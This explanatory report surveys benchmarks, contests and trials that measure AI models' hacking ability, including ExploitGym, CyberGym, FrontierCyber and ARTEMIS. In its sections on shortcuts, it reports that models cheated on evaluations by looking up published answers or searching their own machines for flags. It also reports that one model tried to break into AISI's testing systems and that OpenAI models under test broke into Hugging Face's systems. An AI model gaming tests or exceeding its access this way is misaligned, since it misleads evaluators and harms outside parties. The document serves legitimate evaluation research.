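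Even the browser attacker eventually has to use the exploit on a victim, and Cheng and colleagues point out that there may be only one chance. The exploit's reliability then matters more than how many attempts the model needed to write it, which is a good reason for ExploitBench to require that an attack work three times out of three.

Retries also cost money. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 on average. It made three attempts on each of 41 flaws and fully exploited 18 of them, so each flaw exploited cost about $1,400, including the failed attempts. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on each of these flaws.

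### What the main benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks differ mostly in how much they tell the agent and how far it has to get.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 CTF tasks from four competitions | A description, plus files or a server to attack | Handing in the flag |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | The running application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any of eight results, such as reading secret data or logging in as an administrator |
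| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the patched one |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 systems | A real system, with varying amounts of information | Detecting, exploiting or patching the flaw, as separate tasks |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Retrieving a flag by running unauthorised code, using the intended flaw |
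| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in V8 | Source code, a description and the fix | Up to 16 rungs of partial credit |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and devices | A target, a goal and a starting position | Evidence from the target, such as a hidden flag |

Cybench and CVE-Bench have become too easy for the best models. Cybench's designers rated each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the best of the first eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks, and that no model solved one that had taken people more than 11 minutes. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score. The first agents tested on CVE-Bench exploited at most about 13% of the flaws, but OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark because its models score too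 close to the maximum.

CyberGym is much larger, partly because crashes are easy to check automatically. The agent gets a description of a flaw and a codebase, on average about 390,000 lines long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the original version but not the patched one, which rules out most unrelated crashes.

When *CyberGym* (2025) appeared, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. A year later, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

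A useful attack usually takes much more than a crash, though, so these scores are better evidence that an agent can reproduce flaws than that it can break in. They are also weak evidence that it can find flaws, since the main version of the test describes the flaw to the agent. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 flaws from 139 projects, also tests discovery and repair.

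BountyBench takes its security flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security problems. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485, according to Stanford AI Lab, and researchers can use them to estimate how much an agent's work would have earned.

ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent already has an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs code. Unlike in ExploitBench, it doesn't normally see the fix, and it gets no credit for partial progress.

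Retrieving the flag isn't enough either. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) report in *ExploitGym* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw in only 120 cases. In many of the others, it found a more useful flaw while studying the intended one. Human experts also labelled 58 cases, and one of the benchmark's two AI judges agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

Counting only the intended flaw makes sense for comparing models, because every model then faces the same problem. But 210 is arguably the better number for judging danger, because a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw let them in.

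ExploitGym scores also depend heavily on the settings. In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17%. It solved 204 when it had six hours. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 157 solved tasks with the defences on, it solved 45 of them.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, but it used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks and no time limit, so we can learn very little by comparing Astra's score with Mythos Preview's 17%. A perfect score is probably impossible. The designers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws in the original version could be exploited in this way with the defences off. If that also holds for the revised version, Astra solved around two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

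FrontierCyber is the benchmark most like the demonstrations on real software. The targets include phones, databases and browsers, and nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. In one challenge, the agent controls an app without special permissions on a real phone and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that every model gets the same goal, tools, information and starting access, but can choose its own route.

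Nobody knows the solution in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers things like how closely experts have already examined the code and how strong the defences are, then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

It also plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, a browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal.

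### What comparing models adds

Astra's attack on the hardened browser couldn't show how much better it was than Sol, but the benchmarks can:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's 20 newer V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, revised version | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
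| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, a gap of 23 percentage points. If we treat the challenges as independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 8 points either way, so luck is a very poor explanation for it. This calculation isn't possible for a single break-in.

Irregular's breakdown by difficulty is odd, however. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular's labels don't quite seem to match how hard the challenges are for these models. Irregular warns that its prediction for any single challenge may be wrong, but here whole groups are out of order. I would put more weight on the overall gap than on the labels.

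The Elite result is also weak evidence, because a model with a 20% chance of solving each of the seven challenges would fail all of them about 21% of the time.

Irregular argues that discoveries made outside a benchmark can't replace this kind of comparison because they depend on the choice of target, timing, tools and luck. Once a flaw is public, nobody can reuse it as a fair test of discovery. In April 2026, Anthropic relied on demonstrations to show what Mythos Preview could do because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough. ExploitGym soon provided a direct comparison, in which Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15.

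Scores can only be compared within one benchmark. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym come from different tasks and scoring rules, and Siddik cautions against treating such scores as if they were on a common scale.

Even within a benchmark, the harness can change which model scores higher. Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench both with and without coaching messages, which reminded the model to submit its work and use its remaining turns. Without coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside V8's sandbox on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. With coaching, Gemini did so on 8 and GPT-5.5 on 22. Gemini's coached runs had more connection failures, so the messages may not explain the whole drop.

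FrontierCyber's targets are current products, so a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier for a model tested later. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

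## Why benchmark scores mislead or stop being informative

A model's score can be well below or well above its real ability, and a single benchmark can err in both directions. CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in 2024, is the best-known case of testers underestimating models, but a fault also made some of its tasks too easy.

### Weak elicitation

CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit or crash small programs with memory errors. The top scores were 5% on buffer overflows, where input is written past the end of the memory reserved for it, and 24% on a harder set. Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

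Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would break the program. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or fix an attempt that nearly worked. Their harness, Naptime, gave the model a debugger, a way to run scripts, a tool for reading the code, and up to 16 steps per attempt. With Naptime, the top scores rose to 100% and 76%.

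The Naptime tests also allowed more attempts. On the buffer overflow tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% when Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's test with one attempt, and 20% when they allowed 20. With Naptime it scored 71% in one attempt and 100% within ten, so most of the improvement came from the harness rather than the extra attempts.

The rise from 24% to 76% is harder to interpret. The two scores came from different models: GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76%, had scored only 16% in Meta's test. Many of the programs also had an unintended weakness that made them very easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell to 55%. With Meta's prompt, it scored 32% on the same repaired tasks, with the same 20 attempts and method of detecting crashes. The 23-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the harness added.

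Even one sentence in the prompt can affect a score. Naptime's prompt for the buffer overflow tasks left out that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 26% to as much as 72%.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give another example. The reported success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, an older set of CTF tasks, rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on elicitation. They suggest offering open prizes so that a result doesn't depend on one team's ideas about how to use a model, and they tried this with a $7,500 prize pool. Prizes work best for models the public can already use and help much less before a release, when a company most needs to know what its model can do.

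### Refusals and small budgets

Safeguards can reduce a score to zero. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's safety filters on, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit. That score is fair for the public product, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

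Training also makes models refuse some tasks, even with the filters turned off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks. This probably had little effect on its score. It solved about 6% of the others, and at that rate 36 more attempts would have added about two successes. The effect could be much larger for some models. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 62% of attempts in one setting. It refused 13% on the hard challenges, where most other models refused almost none.

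Giving up early has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often stopped after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It used an average of $3.40 of computing per task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6.

Other models keep going until they run out of tokens. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at AISI and two universities examined ten models' attempts at 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, by the study's threshold of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is low, so some of the remaining gains may be small. On two coding benchmarks, however, raising the usual token limits added about one point or less.

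A fixed time limit can also hide progress from one model to the next. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting new flaws after two hours, so a longer limit widened the gap between them.

The AISI study recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets, which shows both what attackers with little money could do and what a government might manage.

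### Answers in the training data

Most benchmark tasks come from old contests or published flaws, so a model may have seen the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI hacking systems, describes an extreme form in which the model invents a whole session, including the computer's replies, and produces a memorised flag without interacting with the target.

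*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tried to measure how much contamination matters. It tested three models on NYU CTF Bench, whose tasks come from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and on five live contests in 2025 whose tasks were new. The models solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones.

The live contests may have been harder. Lee and colleagues therefore reran two of the models on the old tasks, this time telling them not to use anything they already knew about the task. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop is some evidence of memorisation, but it could plausibly be chance, and nobody can check whether a model followed the instruction.

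The models in that study are also old. GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, did much worse on V8 flaws disclosed after its training data ended than on the older ones in ExploitBench. Some of that gap may be due to memory, but the two sets also differ in difficulty and scoring, so we can't tell how much.

ExploitGym generates a new flag for every run, which makes a memorised flag useless, but the model may still remember how to solve the task. Private tasks and live contests address both kinds of memorisation. But a live contest's tasks are new only once, so testers can't use them to compare this year's model with next year's.

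### Shortcuts past the intended problem

An agent with web access can look up the answers. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of their agents, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with web access on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Of the 210 successes, 78 involved a shortcut, such as searching for a published solution or looking for the flag on the agent's own machine. Counting those 78 as failures lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

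CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had earlier found that in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, the model succeeded because of solutions available online. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Kouremetis and colleagues counted every success in which the model tried a shortcut, even if the shortcut might not have produced the answer. They also hadn't told the models to avoid shortcuts.

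Excluding all 78 successes probably corrects too much, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task without doing so. The study's results are good evidence for this. GPT-5.4 succeeded on ten tasks, only two of them without a shortcut, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation. But when the prompt banned shortcuts, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks without any. The number Claude Opus 4.8 solved without shortcuts rose from 8 to 20.

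With the strictest prompt, the 22 models produced 174 solutions without shortcuts, or about 34% of attempts. By that measure, the original 41.5% was about a fifth too high. The prompt also reduced the share of tasks on which models tried a shortcut from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cutting off the internet and isolating the test machine would prevent shortcuts more reliably than a prompt, but takes more work.

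A lenient grader can inflate scores. CVE-Bench used to give credit for one kind of database attack if a certain command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command where the database would never run it. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a stricter rule that requires the agent to extract data. The change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

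*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that testers need records of the attempts to know which successes a model earned. AISI already checks transcripts by hand before it publishes results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried a shortcut. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it didn't help much, since they described this as wrong less than half the time.

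Publishing the full records of runs lets outsiders check the scores too. Epoch AI was able to rescore most models on ExploitBench under its own rule because the full runs were public. But these records contain worked solutions, which may end up in the next model's training data.

Shortcuts can also be evidence of hacking ability, though not the kind the benchmark is meant to measure. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. Models therefore now need to be contained even during testing.

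### Hints

Many tasks tell the agent things that a real attacker would have to find out. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular measured how much this helps agents running on 2025 models. They built ten websites with flaws based on real incidents. Agents pointed at one site at a time broke into nine of the ten. When given only the domain that hosted all the sites, they broke into fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

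A hint can also mislead an agent. In a real investigation, the two companies gave an agent three web directories from an initial scan. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them and found nothing. A human ran a wider scan and found the exposed system in about five minutes.

Adjustable hints, as in ExploitGym, let testers measure how much each one changes the score.

### Faulty tasks and score ceilings

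Some benchmark tasks are impossible, usually because the people who built them made mistakes. Lee and colleagues found faults, including missing files, in 26 of the roughly 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench. Outside hacking, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

Epoch AI adjusts for this by estimating the score a perfect model could get. It puts CyberGym's ceiling at 95%, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the flaw. For ExploitGym it uses 65%, the midpoint of the designers' estimated range for the share of flaws that can be exploited. Measured against these ceilings, GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% on CyberGym becomes about 90%, and Mythos Preview's 17% on ExploitGym becomes about 27%.

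Neither ceiling is certain. ExploitGym's designers don't have a working exploit for every flaw. The models they tested together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, which shows only that the ceiling is at least about 27%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym's true ceiling is below 95%, partly because the prompt doesn't make clear that the agent must use the described flaw.

Wiz Research and Irregular had a person solve every task first, which rules out impossible ones. But this only works for tasks an expert can solve in a reasonable time. Testers often can't tell whether the hardest tasks are impossible or just too hard for current models.

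### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates models. If that maximum is 95% or lower, the benchmark can be saturated while the best scores are still well below 100%.

CyberGym neared saturation less than a year after its launch in June 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. GPT-5.5 scored only slightly lower, and some people concluded that the two models were almost equally capable. On ExploitGym, which was far from saturated, Mythos Preview solved about 30% more tasks than GPT-5.5.

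A high score on a saturated benchmark is still good evidence that a model can do those tasks, and the benchmark can still tell weaker models apart. But it can't show how much better the newest model is than the last one.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by late 2025 his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells tests run by AI agents, so it has some interest in saying this. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, also separated the leading models well, at least for a few months.

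Models can solve a new test sooner than its developers expect. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50.

Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, was asked to build a version of a popular benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that a single flaw of this kind, called a zero-day, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, the flaws for 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, would cost $2–4 million, and each task would be useful only until its flaw became public. Keeping the flaws secret to protect the benchmark would leave the software's users exposed.

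Testers are also short of time. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days.

Partial credit, as on ExploitBench's ladder, makes a hard benchmark useful sooner, because it distinguishes between models that all fail to finish the task. But it can't delay saturation at the top of the ladder, which Astra has already reached.

### What isolated tasks leave out

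Even a fresh, fair and unsaturated task may be a poor imitation of an attack. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that in a typical CTF task there is always a bug and the agent knows how to reach it. Much of real security research is working out where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control there.

The flag also makes the work easier, because it tells the agent when it has succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without such a signal, their agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. A real attacker has to check those reports or pay someone to do it.

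Most benchmarks have no defenders, so an agent isn't penalized for activity that would be easy to detect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

These omissions mostly make attacks look easier than they are, but the choice of target can make them look harder. A benchmark gives the agent a particular system to attack, while many criminals will take any victim they can get. An agent that could break into only 2% of companies would probably fail a test on any one network. If a criminal used it against 100 companies and the attempts were independent, it would have about an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

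## Contests and trials alongside human hackers

In one contest, an AI agent solved 20 of 62 hacking tasks and finished ahead of almost 90% of the teams. Readers who don't know the tasks will understand the ranking much more easily than the task count. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the AI side of the contest for Palisade Research, think such comparisons are also more useful to policymakers than ordinary benchmark scores.

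Contest tasks are usually new, so an AI is less likely to have memorised the answers. But its rank depends on who else entered and how hard they tried, and the rank doesn't show how far apart the competitors were.

### Two contests in March 2025

Palisade's AI vs. Humans contest lasted 48 hours and had 20 tasks in codebreaking and reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov picked tasks that an agent could solve on its own machine, and wanted the set to be hard enough that one of their older agents would solve about half. The tasks turned out to be far too easy. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the others solved 18, 14 and 14.

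The four agents that solved 19 tasks came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd because speed broke ties. Anthropic's Claude, which came 30th, started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculated that Claude would otherwise have come 22nd. The title of The Decoder's article, *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, is misleading because 19 human teams finished ahead of the best agent.

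That agent was CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on its harness. Palisade's own entry, off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for CTF tasks, finished one place behind.

The agents did much worse the following week at Cyber Apocalypse, a large annual contest with 62 tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks required interacting with other machines, which Palisade's harness wasn't designed to do. Its Claude Code entry solved five tasks and came 2,496th. CAI was again the best agent, solving 20 tasks and coming 859th. From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents had a time horizon of about an hour.

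CAI's rank is hard to interpret because its developers stopped it after three hours of a contest that lasted days. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI was 22nd when they stopped it. Its final rank probably understates what it could have done, but 22nd place probably overstates it, because agents often solve the easier tasks quickly and then slow down. At an invitation-only Airbnb contest in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and was in 4th place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

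### Which teams to count

An agent's percentage ranking depends on which teams are counted. According to Petrov and Volkov, the best agent at AI vs. Humans was in the top 5% of registered teams, but in the top 13% of teams that solved at least one task. At Cyber Apocalypse, the corresponding figures were 10% and 21%.

The table gives the exact shares and adds two contests. Anthropic entered picoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, and Reworr, Petrov and Volkov tested GPT-5 at ASIS CTF for *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025).

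| Contest in 2025 | AI system and rank | Position among registered teams | Position among teams that solved a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, 20th | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, 859th | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| picoCTF | Claude, 297th | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 |
| ASIS CTF | GPT-5, 25th | Top 3.5% of 715 | Top 6.8% of 368 |

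Registration totals include people who signed up but never played, and outranking them doesn't demonstrate skill. But counting only teams that solved at least one challenge leaves out teams that tried and failed.

Few contests publish the number of teams that attempted a task, but Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives it for NeuroGrid, a contest held in November 2025. Of 1,337 registered human-only teams, 958 attempted a task and 441 completed one. The 958 seem the fairest group to count, and they are more than twice as many as the teams that completed a task.

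The choice of which teams to count also changes how large AI's advantage looks. Among all NeuroGrid teams that attempted a task, those with AI agents solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one task, the ratio was about 1.7. The best human-only team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI team solved 32. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list NeuroGrid as a first place for CAI, but CAI came first only among the AI teams. Neither ratio measures what AI contributed, because people supervised the agents and nobody assigned teams to use AI or not.

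OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions* describes a comparison with an even larger group. Tenzai, a startup that sells automated security testing, compared its agent with 125,000 human competitors. The 99% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them made a serious attempt.

The choice of contest can matter even more. A month after placing 297th at picoCTF, Claude entered two of the hardest contests, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, and solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

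### GPT-5 as a contestant and as a case study

GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF, 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. A person either pasted each task into ChatGPT or used Codex. ChatGPT's solutions were sometimes wrong, but it corrected them after receiving the error message. GPT-5 solved ten tasks across the three contests, but Reworr and colleagues don't give the total number of tasks, so we can't calculate its success rate.

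The study is also a demonstration, because it explains three of the solutions in depth and includes full transcripts. In a task called Empties, GPT-5 received 19 signed messages and the code that had signed them, and had to recover the secret key. The code used random noise to hide the key, a long string of ones and zeros. GPT-5 found a way to extract 760 noisy readings of each digit. The noise flipped about 42% of the readings, but it would have had to flip 50% to hide the digit completely.

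A digit of 1 therefore produces about 441 ones on average, and a digit of 0 about 319. If the readings are roughly independent, these counts typically vary by only about 14 by chance, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

In Triple Flavor, GPT-5 had to break three layers of encryption. It found a way to cancel out the first layer and attack the other two separately, which cut the work from about 2⁷⁸ operations to 2²⁸. In Control, GPT-5 used a simulator's code to work out how a power supply behaved, then wrote a program that kept the voltage close to a moving target.

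These solutions are strong evidence that GPT-5 could do difficult hacking-related work on problems it hadn't seen. They are weaker evidence of how it reasoned, because Reworr and colleagues couldn't see its private reasoning and had to reconstruct much of the explanation afterwards.

GPT-5's best result was at ASIS CTF, where it finished above 93% of the active teams. The report's headline claim is that AI "outperforms 93% of human experts" in elite contests, but these were teams rather than individuals, and all we know about most of them is that they solved at least one task. GPT-5 also finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, a seemingly stronger result, though Reworr and colleagues don't say how many of those teams' members took part.

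Some of the supporting claims are also too strong:

- The introduction mentions "controlling simulated power grid systems", but the task involved a single power-supply circuit.
- Reworr and colleagues write that fewer than 10% of human teams solved each of the three tasks. They have no figure for Triple Flavor, because the contest's website closed soon after the event.
- GPT-5 took 35 minutes on Empties, compared with a median of nearly six hours for the human teams that solved it. The human clock started when the organisers published the task, so it includes time teams spent on other tasks or asleep. The fastest team took 25 minutes.

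The data support the more modest claim that GPT-5, with a person passing it tasks and error messages, could finish in roughly the top 7–10% of active teams.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Contest tasks are small, and each has a known answer. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a trial much closer to professional work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for flaws in a university's computer science network of around 8,000 machines. AI agents worked on the same network, and both the professionals and the agents started with the access of an ordinary student.

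Lin and colleagues built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to helper agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They tested one version that used GPT-5 and another that used a mix of models. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity.

| Participant | Rank | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
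|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 13 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 11 | 6 | $18 |
| Average professional | – | 7.1 | 6.9 | About $60 |

The mixed version beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second or third if ranked only by the difficulty, seriousness or number of its valid findings, so its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula.

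However, the formula doesn't deduct points for bad reports, and ARTEMIS made more of them than the professionals did. Across both versions, 7 of its 22 submissions were false or duplicates, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, it reported that a default password had worked because the server replied "200 OK", when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Ordinary software can catch some mistakes like this. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how the AI tool XBOW reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting flaws, with 285 reports, by using checks that didn't rely on a language model.

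The second place and the $18 hourly cost in the study's summary belong to different versions. The version that came second cost about as much an hour as a professional. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version, $66 with the mixed version and $87 with the average professional at $60 an hour. These figures count trivial and serious flaws alike and leave out the wages of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time.

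The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent, a simpler harness. Claude Code refused the task.

People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because modern browsers wouldn't load its page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main difficulty was probably noticing where to look.

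The ARTEMIS test gives better evidence about real networks than a CTF can, but little about defended ones, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also small, with ten people and one run of each version, so we can't conclude that ARTEMIS would usually beat most professionals.

Some contests have live opponents, but Claude's results in them come from defending. It placed 6th of 9 in a regional college contest where human attackers tried to disrupt each team's network, though it didn't have to protect some of the physical equipment that the students did.

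### People and AI on the same team

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new tasks. They gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant and recorded the conversations. They also ran four autonomous agents on the same tasks, using the Claude models available to the participants.

The best agent placed second, solving 12 tasks and scoring 4,900 of 7,700 points at a cost of about $95. It had up to three attempts at each task. Most of the 41 human participants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a capture-the-flag contest before, so second place here is much less impressive than it would be among professionals.

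Most teams did worse than the agent even though many of their members could use the same models. Participants had expected to work through problems with the assistant, but most often they pasted in the whole task and asked for a solution. They also tended to run its commands without checking them and typically sent back the output within 23 seconds, in effect doing by hand what a harness does automatically. Participants with more experience using AI for security tasks succeeded at 62% of what they tried with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less.

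The best agent did better with more skilled guidance. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to return to the five tasks it had failed and give it hints. It solved two more, which would have put it first with 5,700 points. On one task, it had wasted its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display, until a person steered it towards studying the code.

The developers already knew which tasks the agent had failed, so this wasn't a contest win. The study also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody randomly assigned who got the assistant.

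### When the other teams use AI too

In 2026, a rank among human teams became much harder to interpret, apparently because so many of those teams were using AI. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of picoCTF data. In 2025, 1,500 points separated first place from 50th. In 2026, each of the top 50 teams solved every challenge. The average share of teams solving a hard task rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18%. The data don't show who used AI, but Kearns and colleagues consider AI use the most plausible main cause, and the change was so fast that an improvement in students' own skills is unlikely to explain it.

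Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes first-hand the same change at BSidesSF, a contest of easy to medium difficulty. Sixteen teams solved every task, and the top ten had fully automated their work. The writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. Because so many teams tied, speed decided the winner, which favoured those who could pay for more agents.

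At Hack The Box's 2026 team contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Fifteen teams finished every task, up from three the year before. The organisers don't claim that AI caused the improvement, since the tasks and the field had also changed, and strong teams may have adopted agents sooner.

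Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI still couldn't solve most tasks at the hardest contests on its own, but its examples were from 2025. In August, the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that its researchers had won the car-hacking contest at DEF CON with the help of several AI agents. They beat 82 other teams and solved everything in half the allotted time.

Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai used AI to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. It used models from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

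Some organisers are trying to preserve a human standard. Sylvie, who helped run the RITSEC contest in 2026, describes banning the use of language models to solve tasks and enforcing the ban strictly. The Kalmar contest let teams declare that they had made little use of AI and ranked those teams on a separate scoreboard. That scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie.

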